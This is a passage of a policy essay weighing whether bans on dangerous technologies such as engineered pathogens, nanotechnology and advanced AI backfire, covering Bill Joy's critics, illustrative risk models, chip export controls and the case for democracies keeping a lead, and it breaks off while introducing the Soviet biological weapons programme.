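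Stock's general rule was that people will use a technique once it is fairly cheap, thousands of laboratories can perform it, and a sizeable part of the public wants it. In 1998 he said that someone would probably clone a human within a decade, and Ian Wilmut, one of the scientists who had cloned Dolly the sheep, angrily called him irresponsible. Nobody has yet produced credible evidence of a cloned child. This does not refute Stock's rule, since he thought that cloning had limited appeal and was not yet safe, but the rule does not imply that every feasible technique will be used. It applies much better to medical research that might teach someone how to make a virus that could kill millions than to the virus itself, which hardly anyone wants.

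In his debate with Fukuyama, Stock added that a ban would make the technologies more dangerous. He said embryo selection leaves no trail, so any serious attempt to block the research behind it would drive the work "out of sight" and hide the first signs of medical or social trouble. In the book, he similarly argued that some people will try new procedures as soon as they can, and that everyone else can learn from these attempts if they happen in the open. Like his advice to wait for real problems, this argument suits fertility treatments better than weapons, although governments benefit from knowing who is working with dangerous microbes.

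Stock expected a ban to benefit the rich. Germany had made screening embryos a crime, and Germans who could afford it went to Brussels or London. In *Redesigning Humans*, a review of Stock's book, the philosopher Levy reports that Stock expected a ban in one country to move research to another, and that he preferred regulation that would prevent excessive risks. Levy replied that the 2.8 billion people then living on less than two dollars a day had no realistic prospect of genetic enhancement at any price. Either way, a couple who travel abroad to choose an embryo do not threaten anyone else's life.

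Stock addressed terrorism more directly in an interview for American public television. He told Lawton, in *Gregory Stock*, that the real dangers of biology lay in its use to create new diseases and terrorist weapons, and that regulation would mostly not constrain such uses. His claim implies that rules would fail to stop the worst people, but not that they would backfire.

Stock's account of how science advances gives some reason to doubt that a ban would help the worst actors. He dismissed the idea that the reshaping of human genetics depended on evil researchers hidden in a laboratory in Argentina. He pointed out that the people then trying to clone humans would have had no hope of success without decades of mainstream research on in vitro fertilisation. If hidden groups depend so heavily on mainstream science, a ban that stops the mainstream work also holds them back.

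Other readers objected to the word "inevitable" in the book's subtitle. In *Redesigning Humans*, a review from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, the reviewer quoted Stock's advice that if biological manipulation is a slippery slope, people are already sliding down it and "may as well enjoy the ride". The reviewer answered that people stop on slippery slopes all the time, since few who tell a small lie go on to commit fraud, and that no particular choice about genetics is certain, even though humanity will certainly have to make some. This is a fair reply, though one person can stop partway more easily than nearly two hundred governments with competing interests.

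### The argument in full

The complete argument, assembled from its various authors, has five steps:

1. No ban will cover everyone, because some governments, companies or groups will refuse to join it.
2. Some of those who are subject to the ban will evade it and carry on in secret.
3. The most responsible researchers will obey the ban and stop.
4. When they stop, society loses knowledge that it needs for its defence.
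5. The people who carry on will therefore be more dangerous than they would have been without the ban.

The argument that a ban would fail requires only that some people refuse to accept it or evade it, since the work would continue either way. Critics of a ban conclude that it would make catastrophic misuse more likely. This conclusion depends mainly on people losing the knowledge needed to defend against misuse.

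Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised both great benefits and military power. States had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from pursuing work that is easier to conceal. He was right that such work is harder to detect, but he overstated the failure to contain nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, nine countries have them, and many others that could have built them have not.

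Economic competition is another argument against relinquishment. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called relinquishing technological progress "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, who argued that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because advanced medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich industrial economy. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, but disagreed with Kaczynski about which were greater.

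This entanglement of good and bad uses is a strong objection to giving up a whole field, since a country without molecular biology would also lose many of its medicines. It is a much weaker objection to giving up one organism or design, such as a more contagious influenza virus, which no hospital needs. Kurzweil himself supports fine-grained relinquishment, which requires that people can separate at least some of the bad parts from the good.

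Governments also worry that their rivals would comply less than they would. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research organisation, argues that a great power will need its own advanced AI for economic and military reasons. It expects regulation, particularly of the kind China has proposed, to do little to calm the rivalry between China and the United States and to put the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage. Even without terrorists or secret laboratories, a government that keeps an agreement falls behind a rival that signs it and breaks it, and the usual remedy is verification.

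Kurzweil warned that people would evade a ban, and that their underground work would be "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and would give terrorists "a monopoly on deadly expertise". The loss of ethics and regulation matters most if otherwise respectable groups go underground, such as a state laboratory or a company with a valuable product to finish, because terrorists would not have followed the safety rules anyway. The monopoly would also take a long time to form, since biologists would keep their expertise after a ban began. It would grow as they retired and as the outlaws learned things that nobody else knew.

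John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the same argument to AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He thought AI research was too easy to hide for a ban to work. This applies more to copying and running a finished model than to training today's most capable systems, which takes data centres too large to conceal easily.

Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes Ralph Merkle, who devised the broadcast architecture for nanomachines, as saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If 99.99 per cent of people comply, he argued, the remaining 0.01 per cent will be the ones who develop the technology.

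In a field of a million researchers, 0.01 per cent is a hundred people. That might be enough to alter a virus, but the Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand. Merkle also assumes that the hundred would reach their goal without the discoveries, tools and suppliers that the other 999,900 would have provided. Even if they eventually did, a delay of twenty years would be valuable, especially if other people used the time to prepare.

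John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, argued that relinquishment would leave the majority who obeyed it unprepared for whatever the minority developed. Max More agreed, writing that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". He thought partial relinquishment would increase the chance of disaster by disarming responsible people while hateful and authoritarian people kept their powers.

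The comparison with disarmament works only where the abandoned research would have protected someone, as a country's missiles may deter an attack. Ending experiments that try to make a virus more contagious may not hinder vaccine development, or it may remove early warning of a mutation that could occur naturally. Biologists disagree about how often such experiments have helped.

Kurzweil's example of defensive knowledge was the computer virus. People had feared that malicious programs would destroy computer networks, but programmers developed defences against each new kind, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. To build those defences, programmers had to collect hostile code, take it apart and run it. A law against having such code would have stopped this work but done little to stop the anonymous people who wrote the code. Software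 is easier to protect than people are, however, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a few hours, while a new vaccine takes months to make and longer to distribute.

### The price of enforcement

Joy's critics also objected to stricter enforcement as a response to evasion. In the debate with Fukuyama, Stock said that a serious effort to block beneficial technologies would require policies so "harsh and intrusive" that they would do far more harm than the technologies. He pointed out that the American government had spent vast sums on its War on Drugs without keeping people from harmful substances, and he thought it had no hope of keeping them from things they considered good for them. Kurzweil had told Joy in person that relinquishment would probably require a militaristic state, and More expected it to end in authoritarian control and still fail.

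This objection is strongest if Joy was right about the danger. If anyone with the right knowledge and some cheap equipment can make a plague, inspectors would have to watch colleges, small companies and private homes as well as factories, and perhaps what people read. If the work still requires rare machines or materials, the police can watch the few firms that sell them, and most people would hardly notice. But fewer people could then cause a catastrophe. A ban is therefore easiest to enforce before the technology becomes cheap and widespread, which was one of Joy's reasons for wanting to act early.

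The comparison with drugs is less convincing for weapons. Millions of people buy drugs, and their money keeps dealers in business however many the police arrest, but no such market exists for engineered diseases. The comparison suits Stock's own subject, human enhancement, much better, because he expected many people to want it.

Stock and Fukuyama also disagreed about existing bans on choosing a child's sex, which many parents wanted to do. Stock wrote in his book that testing a fetus for this purpose was illegal in much of the world but common, and he cited a study in Bombay in which 7,997 of 8,000 aborted fetuses were female. In the debate, he said that China had long prohibited the practice, yet many more boys than girls were born there. Fukuyama replied with the example of South Korea, where the government noticed a severe imbalance in the early 1990s and began enforcing its existing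 laws. By 2002 the ratio in South Korea, still a democracy, was much closer to normal.

Stock answered that if South Korea could correct the imbalance after it appeared, other governments could wait as well. He may be right about sex selection, which takes about twenty years to produce a shortage of brides. But South Korea's experience is evidence against his claim that such practices are virtually impossible to control. Changing attitudes towards daughters probably helped, so the law may explain only part of the correction.

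Any government that believes a few individuals could kill millions will want to watch people, whether or not it bans the research. Kurzweil's alternative to a broad ban also included surveillance, and he noted that intelligence agencies already searched telephone calls for particular words and that the FBI had a system called Carnivore for monitoring email. A ban adds to the surveillance because police must look for forbidden work as well as for attacks. But it also makes suspects easier to identify, because anyone found altering dangerous viruses is breaking the law, and detectives don't have to work out which of thousands of lawful laboratories is planning harm.

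### When a ban would raise the danger

A simple calculation shows what the argument that bans backfire needs in order to succeed. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of real risks. The formula is:

expected successful attacks = n × c × (1 − d)

Here n is the number of attempted attacks in a year, c is the chance that an attempt produces a working weapon, and d is the share of working weapons that defences stop. Suppose that without a ban there are ten attempts a year, each has a one-in-ten chance of producing a working weapon, and defences stop 80 per cent of those weapons. The attempts then produce an average of one weapon a year, and one weapon in five gets past the defences, which gives 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years.

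Now suppose a ban ends much of the research that the defences depended on, and d falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The share of weapons that gets through rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5. The ban therefore increases the danger unless it also cuts n × c, the expected number of working weapons, by more than that factor, which in this example means from 1 to less than about 0.29.

| Situation | n | c | d | Expected successful attacks a year |
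|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| A ban that discourages some attackers but does not hinder the rest | 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| A ban that discourages most attackers and hinders the rest | 2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| A narrow ban that discourages some attackers and leaves defences intact | 6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the ban prevents four in ten attempts but still more than doubles the expected number of successful attacks, because the loss of defences outweighs the prevented attempts. In the third, the ban's benefits outweigh the same loss of defences, because only two groups try and each is half as likely to succeed as in the second row. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 18 per cent without a ban, 35 per cent under the unsuccessful ban and 7 per cent under the successful one.

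The last row shows why many of Joy's critics preferred fine-grained relinquishment. It discourages no more attackers than the ban in the second row, but it lets work on vaccines, detectors and treatments continue, so the danger falls. According to More, Drexler gave similar advice for nanotechnology. Engineers would design their machines to stop working without an essential ingredient that is rare in nature, and would otherwise continue their research.

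In this model, Merkle's claim holds only if a single violator is enough to produce the weapon, and a ban backfires only if defence also depends on the work the ban forbids. Suppose a ban stops everyone except one group that is certain to succeed, so n and c are both 1. The expected number of working weapons is then the same as without the ban. If d stays at 0.8, the expected number of attacks is still 0.2, and the ban has achieved nothing, as Merkle said. If d falls to 0.3, expected attacks rise to 0.7, and the ban has made things much worse. But if the remaining group has only a one-in-ten chance of success, expected attacks fall to 0.07 even with the weaker defences.

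The model also helps explain why Joy and his critics talked past each other. Suppose Joy was right that defences are weak, and d is only 0.2 without a ban. A ban that halves d to 0.1 raises the share of weapons that get through from 0.8 to 0.9, an increase of one-eighth, so people are safer even if the ban reduces the number of weapons by only 12 per cent. But if defences are excellent and a ban lowers d from 0.99 to 0.95, the share that gets through is five times as large. People who trust defences therefore have much more to fear from a ban than people who think defences are nearly useless.

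The effect of a ban depends on how many groups would carry on in secret, how far the ban would hinder them, and how much a country's defences rely on leading the research. These are questions of fact that no formula can settle. The effect would also change over time. The loss of published research might hinder attackers within a few years, while existing vaccines would keep working for much longer. Alternatively, a ban might stop research on defences just before it produced something useful.

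The model counts only deliberate attacks. This favours the critics of a ban, because a ban could also prevent accidents in lawful laboratories. Suppose a hundred such laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of an accident as deadly as an attack. They add 0.1 to the expected number of disasters, which brings the total without a ban to 0.3. If a ban closes all of them but otherwise produces the bad result in the second row, the total is 0.42, which is still worse. But if each laboratory's chance of an accident is three in a thousand, the total without a ban is 0.5, and the same ban reduces it to 0.42.

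It also leaves out the benefits that people would lose, an omission that favours Joy. Because of this loss, More called relinquishment unethical as well as unworkable. He wrote of the billions of people who suffer from diseases that genetics and nanotechnology might cure, and of those who were already regaining their hearing or sight through implants. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy's version made sense only if relinquishment would greatly reduce the risk of extinction without much sacrifice, and he denied both.

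More's objection to what a ban would give up is strong against a ban on all of genetics, but almost irrelevant to a ban on mirror bacteria. He also wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be right even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the progress of the species more than mere survival. This is harder to accept, since learning and progress require survival.

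His ranking of the dangers also looks less convincing now. He left genetic engineering out of his argument because he considered it insignificant compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, but engineered disease is still the clearest example of a weapon that could spread by itself.

### Whether society can steer technology

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and Stock wrote that no law would stop people from modifying themselves. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argued that the optimists and pessimists were making the same mistake. Both looked at what a technology could do, assumed that it would develop in a straight line, and either welcomed the result or dreaded it. They ignored the customers, courts, regulators, protesters and professional bodies that change how a technology develops.

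Some of their examples came from the history of nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat homes and drive cars, and that society would no longer have classes or nations. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about a hundred. Costs, technical problems, public protests and political decisions all affected the outcome.

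In the more recent case of genetically modified food, the industry appeared unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years European regulators, Indian farmers and consumers in several countries had brought much of it to a halt. Aventis earned less than $1 million by licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces of it turned up in other crops. This happened without a worldwide ban or a police state, which is good evidence against the view that only totalitarian methods can slow a profitable technology. It is much weaker evidence about weapons, because people who work in secret don't depend on customers.

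Brown and Duguid also doubted that a replicator could easily destroy humanity. A replicator depends on its surroundings, and a virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts. People can also organise against a replicator, as they did against disease by introducing sanitary laws and reporting infections. But a virus can avoid running out of hosts by killing slowly. HIV can spread for years before its carriers fall ill, and it has killed more than 40 million people despite an enormous international effort against it.

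Some of Brown and Duguid's own predictions show how difficult forecasting is. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic ability or common sense of a five-year-old, and reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the likelihood of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Computers now converse fluently on almost any subject. They had warned against assuming rapid progress, but it can also be a mistake to assume that an old obstacle will remain.

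Brown and Duguid worried that exaggerated fears could also do harm. The economist Thomas Malthus wrongly calculated that population would outgrow the food supply, and his work helped to justify harsh laws against the poor in nineteenth-century Britain. Brown and Duguid feared that people who overestimated the new dangers might come to regard civil liberties as an expendable luxury. This supports the objection that enforcing a ban could lead to a police state, but it applies equally to anyone who uses the same fears to justify secret weapons research or mass surveillance.

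They pointed out that modern scientists, unlike Dr Frankenstein, work in laboratories that compete, share staff and depend on one another, so people are "looking over each other's shoulders all the time". This makes it easier to notice dangerous work and trace a release to its source, and it spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. A broad ban would break up much of this network, while a narrow one could leave most of it in place. People who continued in secret would escape their colleagues' attention but also lose their help.

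## The case for democracies staying ahead

Critics who expected a ban to fail still had to say what should take its place, because most agreed with Joy that the technologies were dangerous. One answer was for democracies to keep a lead in each technology so that they could deter misuse and defend against it. Joy himself moved slightly towards this policy in 2003, with his remark about a head start.

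The best case for democracies staying ahead begins with the prediction that someone will develop these technologies whatever democracies decide. If so, democracies can choose only whether to understand them before or after their enemies do. People who have studied a form of attack can stop it more easily, and a government that answers to voters and courts is less likely than a dictatorship to use a great advantage for conquest. This argument doesn't require perfect defences or unusually virtuous governments.

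### Four ways a lead could protect people

A lead might reduce the danger through deterrence, defence, influence over rules, or extra time.

Deterrence works when an enemy holds back because it expects punishment or no gain. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, gave the example of military robots such as the Predator drone, of which the United States had ten in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007. He thought such machines would make armies less vulnerable to chemical and biological weapons, so an enemy would have less reason to use such weapons. The threat of punishment works best on states, which have cities and armies to lose. It did little to deter Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

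Defending against a threat depends on knowing how it works. Influenza viruses need an enzyme called neuraminidase to break out of the cells they infect. Chemists used detailed knowledge of the virus to design drugs such as Tamiflu, which block the enzyme, and did not need to build a more dangerous virus to do so.

A leading country can also influence the rules that others follow. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed that institutions receiving federal research money buy DNA only from companies that screen orders and check their customers. Any company that wants to sell to those institutions then has a reason to screen, wherever it is based. The New Atlantis' *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* warns that Western countries are losing this kind of influence over the ethics of genetics. China's progress in AI, and its willingness to experiment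 with genetic enhancement, could give it at least an equal say. But this influence comes from money and customers as well as better science, so a country can lose its technical lead and keep much of its power over the rules.

Finally, a lead gives a country time to test new systems. A country that is two years ahead can test a system for a year and still finish first, while one that is a month ahead cannot. But testing shortens the lead, which leaves less of it for deterrence, and a government that wants the largest possible military advantage will be reluctant to stop and test.

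### Early arguments for moving faster

Kurzweil expected defences to grow along with the threat, as they had against computer viruses. In Communications of the ACM, he anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He argued that this makes people more willing to release them and others less determined to stop them, so the response to a lethal threat would be far more serious. He was probably right that people would try harder, but they might still fail, as they have so far in seeking a vaccine against HIV. Kurzweil was writing about the defences of society as a whole, and his argument does not depend on any one country being ahead of another.

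Glenn Reynolds, a law professor and Foresight Institute board member, argued for developing nanotechnology quickly. In a reply to Joy excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he wrote that dangerous uses may have the advantage while the technology is young, but that people can probably contain them once it matures. Limits on research might therefore lengthen the "window of vulnerability" between the weapon and the defence. He repeated this case for faster research in *Popular Mechanics*, in a passage Peterson quotes in *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*, adding that war rockets came before missile interceptors and biological warfare before antibiotics.

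Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a full defence against it in thirty, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between the two.

| Change in pace | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 | 18% |
| All research at half speed | Year 20 | Year 60 | 40 | 33% |
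| All research at double speed | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 10% |
| Dangerous research alone at half speed | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 10% |
| Defensive research alone at double speed | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 5% |

Reynolds was right that slowing everything can make people less safe, but slowing only the dangerous research does as much good here as speeding everything up, and speeding up only the defence does better than either. The table's figures also depend on haste not making any single year more dangerous. If doubling the pace raised the yearly risk to 2 per cent, ten years of exposure would carry an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, and going faster would have gained nothing. If Joy was right that no adequate defence will ever arrive, faster research would only bring the danger sooner.

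A later economic model, discussed in the essay *AI acceleration* in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, supports part of the argument. The model comes from *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, as people grow richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth makes this happen sooner, so people live for fewer years with dangerous technology and weak protection. The benefit is smaller if the danger lies mainly in the moment of discovery, such as the first test of a new organism, because a faster-growing society still has to make the same discoveries.

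Reynolds opposed secret government development of nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) compared prohibition, restriction to military use, and civilian research under modest regulation, and preferred the last. Open civilian research helps defenders everywhere because they can read the results, though rival governments can read them too. In an earlier article, *Wait a Nano-Second…* (July 2000), Reynolds and David Kopel cited the Soviet Union's secret expansion of its germ weapons programme as a warning against giving up nanotechnology.

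Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason*, applied similar reasoning to terrorism in the magazine's 2004 article *The Best BioDefense is BioOffense*. The American government was about to set up an advisory board to review experiments that might, for example, make a vaccine useless or a disease more contagious. Bailey objected that the board would oversee only respectable researchers, who were unlikely to be preparing an attack. He wanted a biotechnology industry able to read a new germ's genome within hours, find the chemical processes it needed to survive, and design drugs to disrupt them.

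Part of this forecast came true. In January 2020, the biotechnology company Moderna settled the design of its coronavirus vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after trials that took most of the year, and by then the virus had spread around the world. Bailey had hoped that strong biotechnology would limit deaths from a biological attack to the number caused by car bombs, but he gave no calculation to support this. He also suggested that nature would probably have produced a truly horrific germ already if one were easy to make. But smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, arose naturally. A terrorist could also select a germ for both how well it spreads and how often it kills, whereas evolution favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill.

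McGinnis wanted the American government to pay for research into "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not decide to harm people. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, much as the National Institutes of Health choose medical research, and the programme would start small and grow if it produced results. If friendly systems kept a head start in computing power, people could use them to find ways to prevent the dangers of other AI. He admitted that this might not work but thought it more feasible than relinquishment. If the United States gave AI up, he argued, rogue states would have more reason to develop it, presumably because a weapon is worth more to a country whose strongest rival does not have it.

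### Whether Stock made this argument

Stock opposed relinquishment but did not make the security case for staying ahead. His letter in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) mentioned neither deterrence nor defence. He wrote that if machines were to transcend humanity, "so be it", and that no technology policy could put the brakes on evolution. Someone who holds that view has little reason to care which country builds the machines.

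Stock came closer when he discussed human genetics. In his debate with Fukuyama, he said that Americans who wished "to lead the way in shaping the human future" had to explore the new techniques, and he asked whether they would leave this to braver people elsewhere. The World's *Author argues U.S. must lead way on bioengineering* (2013) reports that he still expected other nations to lead if the United States did not. This resembles the argument about influence over rules, but Stock was thinking of parents who want healthier or more talented children, not of protection from weapons.

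Fukuyama feared the same foreign competition that Stock saw as a reason to explore the field. He imagined that if the Americans and Germans declined to enhance their children, the Chinese would "charge ahead" and the United States would feel it had to follow. People could then, he thought, end up altering their children without wanting to.

### Advancing protection faster than danger

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more selective policy, which he called differential technological development. Governments and funders would try to slow the technologies that create the greatest dangers and speed up those that reduce them. The last two rows of the table above show this policy.

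Keeping protective technology ahead of dangerous technology is different from leading in everything, because success depends on the gap between the two, whichever country owns them. A country that was first in both vaccines and engineered viruses could still leave the world less safe, while one well behind in genetics could reduce the danger by paying for better masks or cleaner indoor air.

In a 2022 paper on the idea, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk. For a laboratory that studies a deadly virus, these might be better containment, a vaccine, and a harmless virus that carries only one protein from the deadly one. The substitute is the most attractive where it works, because the laboratory can learn much of what it wanted to know without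 keeping the deadly virus.

Funders cannot always tell protective research from dangerous research. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them. Whether it protects people on balance depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act. A funder might give companies that maintain important software access to the system a few months before anyone else, which would use a short lead without trying to extend it.

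Most early advocates wanted a policy closer to Bostrom's than to a race between countries. Kurzweil supported both defensive research and fine-grained relinquishment, and McGinnis wanted extra funding specifically for friendly AI. Reynolds is the main exception, since he wanted the whole field to move faster.

### The policy in American government

Governments now pursue the stay-ahead policy most openly in AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

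The department revised the rules in 2023, and they now rely largely on a score that multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip under the strictest controls. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400. Chinese companies can still develop AI, but the policy is meant to delay their systems by making computing power scarcer and more expensive for them.

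President Trump kept the aim of leading but changed the means. His executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, called for faster construction of data centres, fewer regulations, and exports of complete American AI systems to friendly countries. It also called for research into controlling AI and government tests of whether leading models could help someone build weapons. An order that December sought to discourage state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

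The same month, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Both supporters and opponents of the sales wanted the United States to lead. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while opponents replied that the chips would help those companies catch up.

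Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two "barely controlled" races that June, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He thought only money and physical limits were holding either race back. The government delayed some new models later that summer but did not change its general position. In September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies under which the companies would police themselves.

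### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a version of the policy that a group of countries would carry out together. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same offer than to compete with a stronger group.

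In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that withholding chips from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a lead they could use to build powerful AI more carefully, and that laws binding every company in the democracies could restrain competition among those companies. He also argued that democracies should use AI to defend themselves, but not in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, such as mass surveillance of their own citizens.

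Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had already attacked the 2024 version in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the competition a "suicide race". He argued that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but that both sides would lose badly if either built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, because people were closer to building it than to controlling it. The disagreement is partly about probabilities. If there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody could control the first such system, which country builds it matters only in the other 10 per cent. Amodei's plan could still succeed if the coalition's lead lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to control AGI, but it would fail if a frightened rival sped up and erased that lead first.

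Amodei's company, Anthropic, has made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on reports about its models' risks. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

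This is the backfire claim applied to a single company, and it has some force. A company in second place that pauses alone may let a less careful one lead the field. But the condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies are under most pressure to skip tests. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead and has a commercial interest in finding it too small. If every leading company adopted the same condition, all of them could agree that the danger was serious and none would have to stop. Amodei's September 2026 essay addresses that problem by calling for companies to coordinate their pace.

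### What has to be true for the policy to work

A government that plans to give up part of its lead by pausing has to know how long the lead is. That is hard to measure, because one country may have the best model while another has more chips or more factories that use AI. Tests of published models also miss whatever a rival keeps secret. If a government believes it is two years ahead but is only six months ahead, a one-year pause will leave it behind. It may decide never to pause for fear of making that mistake.

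A leading democracy also has to keep its lead. An article in Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line at which a leader could safely stop, and that faster progress by the leader often helps competitors catch up because knowledge leaks. A company that publishes a discovery, or merely shows that something is possible, saves its rivals much work. Export controls limit this a little because chips are harder to copy than ideas.

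McGinnis thought a ban on AI would fail because people could do the research in a garage, but if that were true, the United States could not expect to stay far ahead either. A lead lasts only if the technology depends on something scarce, such as advanced chips, and inspectors can monitor scarce things too. So a lead is easy to keep under much the same conditions that make a ban easy to enforce.

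The leading country must also be trustworthy. McGinnis argued that self-interest makes the United States trustworthy, because it gains more than other countries do from global peace and prosperity and so has more reason to protect them. But research programmes outlast the governments that start them, and a weapon or a surveillance system built under one president passes to the next. Other countries also have to judge the leading country by what it could do to them, and even a democratic neighbour may prefer not to depend on its restraint.

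Finally, the leader has to use its advantage for protection. Markets do not ensure this, since a company can sell a more capable model to millions of customers but may find no buyer for a better way to detect an engineered disease. The right protection also depends on the threat. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance between states or mainly put destructive abilities within reach of more people. Military superiority may help with the first threat, but vaccines and secure software would do more good than a larger arsenal against the second, especially if the leader shared them.

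### Combining a lead with arms control

Governments can pursue a lead and an agreement at the same time. In December 1979, NATO decided to place new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and a 1987 treaty removed them and their Soviet counterparts. The new missiles gave the United States something to trade, although changes in the Soviet leadership also made the treaty possible.

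A lead can also help with verification. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. An agreement can also give researchers more time than a lead alone would. If they need eighteen months to make a new AI system safe and the leading country is only six months ahead, its rivals have to agree to wait the other twelve.

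The two policies conflict when an agreement would make the lead permanent or end it. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each government asked the other to accept a period of weakness, and they never agreed. A similar dispute could arise over AI. A limit on the most powerful systems would leave the leader ahead, while a shared pause would give the follower time to catch up in everything the pause did not cover.

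Staying ahead also conflicts with inspection, because a country protects its lead by hiding its methods, while inspectors need to see enough of its laboratories to know that it is keeping its promises. Inspectors might avoid part of the problem by checking how many chips a data centre runs, and for how long, without looking at the software. American chip controls give China less reason to cooperate, since they are meant to hold it back, but the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections.

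In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. That September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to begin a dialogue on the most advanced AI, and the American government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Such talks may help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but they do not limit what either country may build.

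## Would banned work continue in secret?

A limit on advanced AI, or on any other dangerous technology, does little good if people who accept it can secretly break it. Kurzweil and More both expected that some would. Several bans have now been in force long enough to test that expectation, as long as we count those who complied as well as those who cheated. If two countries break a ban and 180 keep it, forbidden work continues, as the critics say, but in far fewer places. That should reduce n, the number of attempted attacks in the earlier calculation.

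### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The critics' best case is the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, suggested a separate treaty against biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft in July 1969, four months before Nixon ended the American programme. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then settled the final wording with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. Under the final text, countries promised not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire the weapons. Countries began signing in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975.

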